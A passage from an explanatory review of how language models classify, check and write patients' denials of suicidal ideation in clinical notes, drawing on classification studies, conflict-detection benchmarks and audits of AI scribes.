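The encoders also processed only the first 512 tokens of each note, and up to 69 notes were longer. If one of those notes recorded the patient's answer about suicidal thoughts after that point, the model did not receive it.

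The annotators had no label for a denial, so the model was given the same label for a note in which the patient denied suicidal ideation as for one that never mentioned it. In a later paper on the same notes, Li, Vieira and Fu report near-perfect agreement between annotators (0.95, corrected for chance) but describe conflicting, ambiguous and implicit statements as problems in the records.

### Children in the emergency department

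*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, covering 3,828 visits to emergency departments in Southern California by patients aged 6 to 17. People read the records of every visit and found suicidal thoughts, suicidal acts or other self-injury in 1,760 visits (46.0 percent).

The researchers compared several ways of finding these visits automatically. In one, Llama 3.3 70B scored each note from −3 (definitely no self-injurious thoughts or behavior) to +3 (definitely some), and each visit received the highest score among its notes. In another, software used embeddings to find the five labeled sentences most similar to each new sentence and averaged their labels. A final classifier turned these scores, other fields from the record, or both into a probability.

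The study measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive visit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Diagnostic codes and main complaint | 0.865 |
| All structured fields, without notes | 0.965 |
| Notes, general embeddings | 0.956 |
| Notes, medical embeddings | 0.970 |
| Notes, Llama 3.3 | 0.962 |
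| Structured fields and Llama 3.3 | 0.977 |

The embeddings did surprisingly well, considering how poorly embeddings separate affirmed from denied findings. This may be because clinicians repeat themselves. In a large set of emergency notes, the nearest neighbors of "Patient denies SI" are probably near-copies of that sentence, which already had the right label.

Taking the highest score makes sense if the aim is to miss as few children as possible, because a child may tell a social worker something she denied to a doctor. But one misread denial can then raise the score of the whole visit, even if all the other notes are scored correctly. Visits had seven or eight notes on average.

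The combined method helped most in the patient groups for which codes performed worst. For children with an intellectual disability, the AUROC rose from 0.568, barely better than chance, to 0.933. The combined method's AUROC was lower for children with psychotic disorders (0.867) and disruptive disorders (0.858).

None of these figures measures how well the programs read denials. The appendices give the numbers of false positives and false negatives, but the results and discussion don't include how many involved a denial. The researchers could count these, because annotators marked individual phrases as affirmed or negated in 724 of the visits. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, so a program with a value of 0.977 could still have low precision in a clinic where almost every patient denies suicidal thoughts.

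The study did distinguish missing information from a denial in one place. Nurses used a standard questionnaire on suicide risk and asked the later questions only if the first answers suggested a risk. The researchers recorded an unasked question as a separate value, not as a "no".

### A newer model in Oxford

Tests of newer LLMs on real psychiatric notes are still uncommon, partly because of privacy rules. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a 2026 tutorial for behavioral health, uses synthetic notes. In June 2026, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues published *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, which tested Gemma 3 27B on real notes inside the secure systems of a health service in Oxford.

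The task was to find acts of self-harm and determine when they happened. Suicidal thoughts alone did not count. Two experienced researchers labeled 1,352 notes, and the test used 268 of them. The study compared Gemma with RoBERTa, which was trained on either 542 notes (the number used to refine Gemma's instructions) or 1,084. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Label | RoBERTa, 542 notes | RoBERTa, 1,084 notes | Gemma 3 27B |
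|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm present | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| Self-harm absent | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| Within the last 90 days | 62 | 75 | 79 |
| More than 90 days ago | 12 | 18 | 51 |
| Time unknown | 0 | 0 | 39 |

Gemma 3 clearly outperformed the encoder given the same number of notes, but its lead over the other encoder at detecting self-harm was within the margin of error. Its main advantage was in identifying when self-harm occurred, though even Gemma did poorly on older events. Timing errors matter for denials because "denies self-harm" usually refers to the present, so a program that places an old injury in the last 90 days will find a contradiction that doesn't exist.

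The "absent" label covers both notes that deny self-harm and notes that never mention it, so the 97 percent does not measure performance on denials alone. The test was still harder than a random sample would have been, because a smaller Gemma model had first picked out notes that seemed to contain self-harm. The published scores imply that only a little over a quarter of the test notes described an actual act. Many of the others probably mentioned thoughts, risks or denials, which Gemma 3 27B mostly told apart from acts.

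### What a denial counts as

These studies attach their labels to different things, and this decides what happens to a denial.

| Study | What gets the label | How a denial counts | Positive share (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Palmon and colleagues | Note | As a negation, separate from notes with no clear answer | 1.2 |
| Gkotsis and colleagues | Mention of "suicid*" | As a negated mention | 48 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Woman | As one mention among many | about 14 |
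| Bejan and colleagues | Patient | Overruled by any evidence of intent | – |
| Wiest and colleagues | Admission note | As evidence for two psychiatrists to weigh | about 49 |
| Li and colleagues | Note | Same as silence | 59 |
| Edgcomb and colleagues | Visit | Overruled by other evidence from the visit | 46 |
| Kormilitzin and colleagues | Note | Same as silence | about 28 |

The studies would classify the invented note differently. Palmon and colleagues' program would probably classify it as negated because of "Denies SI, plan or intent". Gkotsis and colleagues' program would skip that sentence, which doesn't contain "suicid", and count the mother's death as an affirmed mention. Bejan and colleagues' reviewers would count the woman as a case because of her attempt in 2019. Li and colleagues' annotators would presumably mark a suicide attempt and exposure to suicide but no suicidal ideation.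 In the Oxford study, the note would count as self-harm because of the 2019 overdose, regardless of how the annotators interpreted tonight's.

A program's reading of a note can be correct by one study's labels and wrong by another's. Patient-level labels also hide errors, because a program that mistakes every denial of suicidal thoughts for a report of them still classifies a patient correctly if she reported such thoughts at another visit.

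*ScAN* (2022) is a public collection of 12,759 labeled notes from a Boston hospital, all from stays with a diagnostic code for suicide or overdose. Garg and colleagues analyzed the marked passages and found 897 that recorded suicidal ideation as present and 554 that recorded it as absent. About 62 percent of these passages affirm suicidal ideation, compared with 1.2 percent of OM1's notes. A classifier trained on the ScAN passages would therefore be trained on a much smaller share of denials than routine care notes contain.

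Garg and colleagues' software found a negation in only 65 percent of the "absent" passages, though some of the others may express absence in ways it didn't detect. In the "present" passages, 28 percent contained a reference to the past, so a model could learn to treat old suicidal thoughts as current. For suicide attempts, the annotators labeled unclear intent separately, but the system built on the collection merged that label with "negative", so the model is trained to treat unclear notes as negative ones. Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier to measure how much harm this does.

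Researchers sometimes look specifically for a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomized trial of alerts that prompt doctors to ask about suicide, reviewers accepted "denied SI" as evidence that the doctor had recorded a risk assessment.

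## When a denial conflicts with the rest of the record

A program that overlooks the word "denies" will report suicidal ideation in a patient who said she had none. A program can also make the opposite error, reading the denial correctly but then ignoring contrary evidence in the record, such as an overdose the same evening. A denial is only weak evidence that a patient is safe, so this error could lead clinicians to send home someone in danger. But software can't discount every denial, because most denials in routine care are probably true.

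### Denials that outweigh behavior

Saha and Edgcomb's *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, published in September 2026, lists "overweighting explicit negation" among the common errors language models make on psychiatric notes. In its example, a model lets "denies suicidal ideation" override the behavior documented in a note.

The tutorial's task is to find emergency notes about children that record suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt, or self-injury without intent to die. A note counts as positive even if the child denies wanting to die. The first prompt asked whether the note contained any of these, and one early answer was "The patient denies suicidal ideation, so the answer is No". Saha and Edgcomb then added a rule that the model may answer "No" only if the patient denies suicidal ideation and the note describes no self-injury.

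All the notes were synthetic. GPT-4o wrote 100 for developing the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 200 for the final test. On the development notes, the small model Llama 3.2 flagged all 50 positive notes but also flagged 5 of the 50 negative ones.

The final test used the larger Llama 3.3 70B. In one version, the model answered yes or no. In the other, it gave a score from −3 (strong evidence against) to +3 (strong evidence for), and a score of −1 or higher counted as a yes. The counts for the scored version are calculated from the published percentages.

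| Form of answer | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 0 | 6 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
| Score from −3 to +3 | 3 | 2 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Two of the three missed notes described children who had burned or scratched themselves to cope with distress and said they were not trying to die. In the third, a child grieving for a pet wanted to die to be with it again but denied suicidal intent. Given the cutoff, the model must have scored all three notes −2 or −3, so it did not treat them as borderline. The same model flagged all three when it had to answer yes or no, so the answer format evidently affected whether it caught them.

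Saha and Edgcomb suspect that the model gave the denials more weight than the injuries in the first two cases, and that the context of grief caused its error in the third. They call these explanations hypotheses because the model made so few errors.

They also warn that the scores do not measure accuracy on real notes. The labels came from the instructions for writing each note, so no clinician had to judge unclear wording. Llama 3.2 wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 negative development notes but about 70 of the 100 negative notes in the final test, where it answered with scores. The answer format may explain part of this increase, but a prompt tuned on one writer's notes may also work badly on another's.

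### Trying the rule on other notes

The invented note contains a denial, but it also describes tonight's overdose and the 2019 suicide attempt. Under the rule, the model should therefore answer "Yes".

That is a sensible answer for tonight, but the rule sets no time limit. The 2019 attempt could cause an alert at every later visit where the note mentions it, even a routine visit years from now.

The rule is also too narrow, because only self-injury can override a denial. Suppose the woman had not taken an overdose and had no past attempts, but her brother said she had told him in the car that she wanted to die. With no self-injury in the note, the rule would permit "No" despite the brother's report. A model might still answer "Yes" because the rest of the prompt is about suicidal thoughts, but the rule wouldn't require it.

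A note that doesn't mention suicidal ideation causes a different problem. Consider "Twisted ankle at soccer. X-ray normal. Home with a bandage." The patient has not denied suicidal ideation, so a model that followed the rule literally could not answer "No". With only two answers available, it would have to flag a child with a twisted ankle for suicidal ideation. A more sensible model would break the rule and answer "No", but a researcher reading the results could then wrongly conclude that the patient had denied it.

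This may have affected the final test. The six false alarms in the yes-or-no version were notes that described emotional distress but no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If those notes also lacked a denial, the model may just have been following the rule. Nobody can check this from the published results because Saha and Edgcomb did not keep detailed logs of these cases.

One proposal is to add an "indeterminate" answer that sends the note to a person for review. That would help with unclear notes, but it shouldn't cover notes that don't mention self-injury, or reviewers would have to read every note about an unrelated problem such as a twisted ankle. Asking the model for separate answers about what the patient said, what other people reported, and what self-injury the note describes and when it happened would be safer. Each answer could then be "not mentioned", and a clinician could see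 a patient's denial next to a recorded overdose.

### What a denial predicts

Many people who die by suicide denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked. In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) reviewed the charts of 76 American patients who, in hospital or soon after discharge, killed themselves or were left in a vegetative state by an attempt. In their last recorded communication on the subject, 78 percent had denied suicidal thoughts and intent.

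The 78 percent figure covers only the 50 charts with information about suicidal ideation, so it represents 39 patients, or about half of the full group. The study also had no comparison group. If 78 percent of similar patients who survived had also denied suicidal thoughts, a denial would not indicate higher or lower risk.

Busch and colleagues found severe anxiety or agitation recorded elsewhere in the charts of 60 of the 76 patients (79 percent) during their last week of life. They summarize one patient's chart for a single day, in which staff recorded three denials of suicidal thoughts along with panic, pacing, hopelessness and a fear of self-harm. The patient died soon after the last denial. A program that extracted only the denials would have quoted the chart accurately but missed almost all of the warning signs.

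A later review of 22 papers, *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021), found a lower figure, with about half of people who died by suicide having denied suicidal ideation in the week or month before. About 30 percent of people who attempted suicide had denied it in the week or month before the attempt.

In the most recent outcome study, from Sweden, Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026) examined the records of all 140 adults who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving a psychiatric ward (*Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*). At the last recorded consultation with a doctor before discharge, only 23 (16 percent) had suicidal thoughts on record. The information was missing for another 18, whom the main analysis counted as having no such thoughts. Excluding them raises the share to 19 percent. This study also had no survivors for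 comparison, and a record without suicidal thoughts doesn't prove that the doctor asked about them.

To learn what a denial predicts, researchers also need to know how often people who did not die by suicide gave the same answer. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies with this information, covering about 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides. As a test for later suicide, expressed suicidal ideation had a sensitivity (recall) of 41 percent, so 59 percent of the people who died by suicide had not expressed it when assessed. Its specificity was 86 percent, meaning that 86 percent of the people who did not die by suicide had not expressed it either.

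These two figures give a rough estimate of how much the absence of expressed ideation should change a reader's view of the risk:

> odds of suicide afterward = odds beforehand × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The multiplier is 0.59 / 0.86, or about 0.69. If 10 in 1,000 patients in a group will die by suicide over the following years, the figure is about 7 in 1,000 among those who express no suicidal ideation and about 29 in 1,000 among those who do. The absence of expressed ideation is therefore mildly reassuring, but most of the risk remains.

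The multiplier is about 0.67 for psychiatric patients, among whom sensitivity was 46 percent and specificity was 81 percent. It is about 0.81 in other settings, such as primary care, because sensitivity there was only 22 percent.

These estimates have three main weaknesses. First, McHugh and colleagues measured whether people expressed suicidal ideation, so their "no" group can include people who denied it and people whose records didn't mention it. The effect of an explicit denial could be larger or smaller than estimated. Second, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97 percent across studies, so an average may not fit any particular clinic. Third, follow-up was long, averaging 9.1 years in the studies that followed groups of people over time. Someone can truthfully deny suicidal thoughts and develop them the next day or years later.

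The records of people who die by suicide also often don't mention suicidal thoughts at all. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes a study of 112 American veterans who died by suicide after contact with a veterans' hospital in the previous year. At the last contact, staff had assessed only 18 of them for suicidal ideation, and 13 of those denied it. In a Swedish study, *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, only 24 percent of people who died by suicide had any suicidal thoughts or behavior recorded in that kind of care during their last two years. A program that treated a missing entry as a denial would greatly overcount the patients who denied suicidal thoughts.

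### The cost of distrusting every denial

Obegi also found that about half of people with suicidal ideation denied it in interviews, but the share of all denials that are false depends partly on how common suicidal thoughts are among the patients interviewed. Suppose 5 percent of a clinic's patients have suicidal thoughts and half of those patients deny them. Out of 1,000 patients, 25 would give a false denial and 950 a true one, so fewer than 3 percent of denials would be false. On a ward where 40 percent of patients have suicidal thoughts and half of them deny it, 25 percent of denials would be false, so the same denial deserves more doubt there.

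Software that raised an alert for every denial would be useless in routine care, because clinicians would soon learn to ignore all its alerts, including the correct ones. In the American notes that OM1 searched, denials outnumbered affirmations by more than 80 to 1.

Affirmed suicidal thoughts are also an imprecise warning. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 referrals to psychiatric services in Scotland. Suicidal ideation was present in 76.4 percent of emergency presentations and was only very weakly associated with suicide. McHugh and colleagues found that 1.7 percent of people who expressed suicidal ideation later died by suicide. If software treated denials as hidden affirmations, it would add a very large number of people to a group in which most will not die by suicide.

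Distrust could also make patients less honest. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, 66 psychotherapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization. A patient who learns that a computer has marked her "no" as suspicious may well feel this fear was justified. Most patients who say "no" would also find that their recorded answers were no longer trusted.

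How clinicians ask may matter more than whether patients are willing to tell the truth. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a study Obegi reviewed in which nearly 60 percent of people who reported suicidal ideation in an app denied it in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi thought that when patients disclose such thoughts on paper but deny them in conversation, "the problem is us." A program can point out that the patient gave a different answer elsewhere, though it can't fix the conversation.

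### Sorting apparent conflicts

Two entries that seem to disagree may describe different times, come from different people, or concern different things. One may also be a copy of an older entry. The table compares a denial from the invented note, recorded at 9 p.m., with entries that could appear in the same chart.

| Other entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clinic note three weeks earlier: "Reports SI" | Her thoughts may have changed |
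| Brother at 9 p.m.: "She told me she wanted to die" | She may have told two people different things |
| "Overdose this evening" | An act, which casts doubt on the denial without contradicting it |
| Next morning: "Overdose this evening. Denies SI, plan or intent." | Probably copied, so not a second denial |
| Nurse at 9:10 p.m.: "Says she is thinking of suicide" | Real conflict that staff need to resolve |

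The first thing to check is when the patient gave each answer. A doctor may write up an evening conversation the next morning, so sorting by the time on the note can put two answers in the wrong order. Even with the right times, a program can't always distinguish a change of mind from reluctance to disclose, as in the study with the app. The program can report both answers, along with when and how the patient gave them, without choosing between them.

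Other people's reports can reveal what a patient leaves out. Psychiatric News (2018) reported on 128 people who survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds and were treated at a Tennessee trauma center. Of these, 29 percent denied having attempted suicide. Psychiatric staff considered the circumstances suspicious in about 40 percent of the denials, sometimes because of witnesses' reports or the patient's own conflicting accounts. Patients who denied an attempt were far more likely to go home than to inpatient care.

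A program should record who made each statement, so that "patient denies attempt" and "witness reports attempt" both remain visible. The witness's statement shouldn't automatically replace the patient's, because a witness can be wrong too.

Small differences in wording can also create an apparent conflict. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, and 332 said no. On a follow-up question about their most severe thought, 46 of the 332 (14 percent) said they had thought they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. Another 127 (38 percent) reported only passive thoughts, such as wishing to be dead.

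Some of the 332 may not have considered their thoughts serious, and others may have remembered more once they saw specific examples. Nearly four in five participants had answered "yes" to the first question, so the percentages wouldn't apply to the general public. But the results show why a program should keep the wording of the question when the record includes it. "Denies SI" in one note and "wishes she were dead" in another may both be accurate if the first clinician asked the patient only about killing herself.

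Self-injury without intent to die is compatible with a denial of suicidal thoughts, as with the two children in the tutorial who hurt themselves to cope with distress. The note is still positive for self-injury, and a clinician should act on it. A program with a single label for thoughts, attempts and self-injury would wrongly flag a conflict in such a note.

Copied text can make a denial look better supported than it is. Clinicians often start a note from an earlier one, so a sentence such as "Denies SI, plan or intent" may appear in five notes although the patient answered only once. Identical wording alone is weak evidence of copying, because many clinicians use the same stock phrase each time they ask. Outdated details are better evidence. If the next morning's note still contains "overdose this evening", the denial beside it was probably copied too. Until somebody confirms that staff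 asked again, a program should count the copies as one denial, made on the first date.

### Tests of conflict detection

Language models can find many inconsistencies in records and documents, but they also make many mistakes in published tests. *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, from May 2026, tested whether models could check hospital notes against structured tables in the same patient's record, such as lab results, prescriptions and vital signs. Annotators examined 8,042 items in 105 notes and found that 2,195 items (27 percent) were inconsistent with the tables.

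The researchers' system splits each note into short passages and extracts the items that could appear in a table. It then works out whether each item is past, current or planned, keeps only the current ones, and searches the tables for evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best of the four language models they tried. Its results below come from the more lenient of two scoring methods, which accepted any clinically reasonable match.

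| Type of note | Items consistent with the tables (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discharge summaries | 58.4 | 77.4 | 71.7 |
| Physician notes | 84.1 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| Nursing notes | 83.2 | 72.5 | 71.6 |

Recall and precision are unusual here because they count every correctly labeled item, not just the conflicts. A program that found every item in the physician notes and called them all consistent would score about 84 percent on both, higher than Gemini, without detecting a single conflict. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because finding the items is itself hard, but the published scores don't show how many conflicts the system caught or how many false alarms it raised.

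The study gives better evidence about time. On a smaller set of notes, removing the step that discards past and planned items lowered precision from 72.3 to 62.9 percent and raised recall slightly, from 77.4 to 80.0 percent. The tables mostly cover the current hospital stay, so a mention of an old illness or a future treatment can easily look like an error. A psychiatric program without such a step would probably compare the 2019 attempt with tonight's denial and report a conflict.

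The researchers also sorted 100 errors from each model by cause. The most common cause was reaching a conclusion before searching for enough evidence. In a psychiatric chart, a model could make the same mistake by stopping its search at "Denies SI".

False alarms are easier to measure when researchers plant the contradictions themselves. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 449 general documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 without one, with an average length of about 37 sentences. The planted sentences included mismatched numbers and feelings, as well as simple negations, such as a statement that a woman never donated her kidney in a document that said she had.

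| Model | Method | Inconsistent documents found (%) | Consistent documents wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | One answer | 76.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | Majority of several answers | 78.7 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | Review of its own answer | 67.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | One answer | 61.6 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Majority of several answers | 61.2 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Review of its own answer | 26.7 | 11.9 |

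When GPT-4o answered only once, it flagged four in ten of the documents that contained no contradiction. At that rate, if 5 percent of charts contained a real contradiction, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false. Having GPT-4o review its answer cut the false alarms by almost two-thirds but made it miss more real contradictions. The same step made Llama miss nearly three-quarters of them, so a hospital would need to test the review step separately on each model.

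Even when GPT-4o correctly flagged a document after one answer, it quoted the planted sentence only 70 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues tried removing the quoted sentences and asking again until the model found no more contradictions, then filtering the collected sentences. This raised the figure to 76 percent but did not change which documents the model flagged. An alert that cites the wrong sentences is hardly better for a clinician than a false one, because she would have to reread the chart to find the problem.

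These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better. The documents also differed from medical records, where repeated text, abbreviations and changes in a patient's condition could cause further false alarms.

A much smaller test comes closer to the problem of patients whose words don't match their condition. Shen, Wu and Yu (2025), in *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, gave four models 20 invented patient accounts, four of which contained contradictions. Two doctors scored each answer from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). In one account, the patient said he felt good but described warning signs of esophageal cancer. GPT-4o scored 3 and did not raise an urgent alert, while Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-Max scored 0.

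Across the four contradictory accounts, DeepSeek scored 1, Qwen 3, Gemini 4 and GPT-4o 7, with 16 being the worst possible total. Four accounts are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that in 2025 some models could already recognize warning signs despite a patient's reassurance, at least when both were in the same short text.

None of these three tests used psychiatric charts. Saha and Edgcomb's notes were psychiatric but synthetic, and their method does not cover reasoning about time across several notes. A test of denials would need whole charts in which clinicians had marked the real conflicts and recorded who said what, and when. It would also need many charts in which the denial agrees with the rest of the record, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by flagging every denial.

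## Reversed and invented denials in AI-written notes

Language models can add false denials to the notes they write, as well as misread denials in the notes they label. AI scribes draft a note from a recorded consultation for the clinician to check and sign. Audits have found drafts that say a patient denied a symptom when the patient had reported it or nobody had asked about it. These false denials were a small share of what the strictest reviewers counted as errors, but the count depends heavily on the reviewers' standard. The audits didn't measure how many errors remain after a clinician signs the note.

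### Four errors

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about poor sleep. A scribe could get her answer about suicidal ideation (SI) wrong in four ways.

| Error | In the consultation | In the note | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial written as a report | She says she has no thoughts of suicide | "Reports SI" | An unnecessary emergency assessment and a false history in her record |
| Report written as a denial | She says she sometimes thinks of ending her life | "Denies SI" | She may go home without a safety plan or follow-up |
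| Invented denial | Nobody mentions suicide | "Denies SI" | The next clinician may assume that somebody asked |
| Missing denial | She says she has no thoughts of suicide | Nothing about suicide | The next clinician can't tell whether anybody asked |

The most dangerous error is writing that a patient denied something they reported, because it hides what they disclosed. An invented denial may be true, but it presents the patient's silence as evidence. Both errors are worded the same way as a genuine denial, so a reader needs the recording or a transcript to tell the three apart.

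A missing denial usually does less harm. But if the woman reports suicidal thoughts a month later, her doctor can't tell from the record that they are new.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. British clinicians had recorded 57 with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two styles of note, bringing the total to 565 notes.

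Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It reported 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the note and the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3 percent of all notes). Because several searches could find the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

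Two clinicians checked separate samples of the proposed errors without knowing which ones the models had rejected. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of the 21 errors the models had kept, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in her sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real. Either the models had rejected many real errors, or the clinicians tended to accept whatever the researchers showed them.

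To measure the effect of the standard, the researchers told Claude Opus 5 to review 1,295 of the proposed errors again, this time accepting any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors accepted (%) | Notes with an accepted error (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8 | 54.8 |
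| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0 | 96.5 |

The instruction alone raised the share of accepted errors more than eightfold, and changing the reviewing model doubled the share of notes with an error. The headline figure of one note in three is therefore near the low end of what this method can produce. A buyer can't compare it with another company's error rate without knowing how that company counted errors.

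### Reversed and invented negatives in the audit

One of the 12 searches looked for reversals, in which the note says the patient denied something they reported, or reported something they denied. It found 167 possible errors important enough to review, and 24 (14.4 percent) remained after review. Those 24 findings are in at most 24 of the 565 notes (4.2 percent), although other searches may have found more reversals.

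Under the more inclusive instruction, Claude Opus 5 accepted between 63 and 94 percent of the proposed errors in every category large enough to measure. If that range holds for all 167 proposed reversals, between 105 and 157 of them would count as errors.

Fox and colleagues also used software to group the surviving findings by similarity, whichever search they came from. Three of the 17 groups relate to negation.

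| Group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | The patient reports inflamed knees and the doctor finds swelling and redness, but the note lists both as denied |
| Counseling that didn't happen and negative history nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | The doctor asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note records the advice as given |
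| Urgent warnings turned into routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | The doctor gives sudden weight gain as a reason to call urgently, and the note links it to a routine appointment |

In all 16 false denials of swelling or redness, the note recorded a reported symptom as denied. These errors came from two of the three products, and 13 were rated critical on a written clinical scale, meaning the error could plausibly affect treatment or safety. Because the 16 errors came from only four consultations, they show that the error happens but not how often.

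The group of 20 is the best evidence of invented denials, but it also includes invented counseling, so the number of invented denials is unclear. The models may also have missed some because of the strict instruction to reject anything that was a normal documentation convention or a justified clinical inference. A reviewer could easily excuse "denies SI" (suicidal ideation) on those grounds if it appeared in a list of routine negatives.

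There is no separate count of missing denials. A search for omitted facts of every kind found 1,284 possible errors, of which 78 were kept. In one case, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note included a new prescription and nothing about allergies. This omission is a missing denial if the patient said no.

The closest case in the audit to a note recording as true something the patient denied also involves an allergy. The patient's answer was inaudible, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Because the patient had chest pain, the mistake could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

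In one of the rejected errors, a doctor had explained which kind of rash would suggest meningitis, and the scribe recorded that the patient had this rash. The reviewing models didn't count this as an error, but the outside clinician did. A scribe that made the same mistake with "Return if suicidal thoughts develop" would record suicidal thoughts the patient never reported. None of the 17 groups concerns suicide, so the audit doesn't measure how often this happens with suicidal thoughts.

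### Negation as a type of hallucination

When a model writes something its source doesn't support, researchers call it a hallucination. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted negation as one of four types of hallucination. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts under 18 setups, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. The transcripts came from the same set of British consultations that Fox and colleagues used. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

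The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47 percent). Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were contextual errors and 20 wrongly linked a cause to an effect. Negations made up 29 percent of the hallucinations and 0.43 percent of all sentences.

The doctors rated 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The article's text doesn't break that number down by type. At the average rate, about 25 of the 56 negations would be major, but the true number may be higher, since Asgari and colleagues call negations the most concerning type. Most of the negations were in the plan section of the notes, where they contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, so many were probably about treatment or follow-up and not about symptoms the patient denied.

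The 1.47 percent hallucination rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. If the 191 hallucinations were spread at random, about 35 percent of the notes would contain at least one, which is close to one note in three. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which published hallucination rates for medical summaries ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, depending on the task and evaluation method.

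*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) sorted hallucinations at a Japanese hospital into the same four types and found no negations among the 19. Nearly half concerned physical function. If negations had made up 29 percent there too, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 700. Rehabilitation summaries may contain fewer denials.

### Instructions that invite a denial

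Asgari and colleagues also tested a revised prompt that told GPT-4 to include all the important negations the clinician had elicited. Across the 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 with an earlier prompt to 10, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. The researchers also changed the layout and several other instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the instruction about negations caused the improvement.

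The revised prompt also required the model to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. If nobody had asked about them, a model could satisfy that rule by inventing a "no", so the prompt required it to write "not mentioned" when the transcript had no information. A hospital that wants every note to address suicidality would need the same safeguard.

### Psychiatrists' notes rewritten for patients

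A model can also change a denial when it rewrites a finished note. For *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (April 2026), Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues translated 63 notes from German outpatient clinics into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, rewrite them in plain, sympathetic language. Three psychiatrists compared the versions and sorted the errors into five categories. In a random sample of 20 notes, they counted 134 errors, or 6.7 per note.

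| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Clinical misinterpretation | 29 | "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient expresses no suicidal thoughts |
| Wrong person | 10 | The patient's difficulty in setting boundaries became her father's |
| Distorted content | 68 | A family doctor's vacation became a possible threat to the patient's care |
| Abbreviations and terms | 12 | "n3", a package size, became "three times a day" |
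| Structure and syntax | 15 | "No more taking Paracetamol", about self-harm, became a statement about stopping a medicine |

The rewording of "No suicidality" keeps the negation but narrows it to suicidal thoughts. The researchers point out that suicidality includes intentions and behavior as well. The new wording also replaces the psychiatrist's judgment with an account of what the patient expressed.

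In the paracetamol example, the patient had been taking the drug, which can destroy the liver, to punish herself, and the psychiatrist recorded that she had stopped. The rewritten sentence is literally correct, but a reader could think she had stopped taking a prescribed painkiller. A check that looked only at whether the negation was preserved would miss this loss of meaning.

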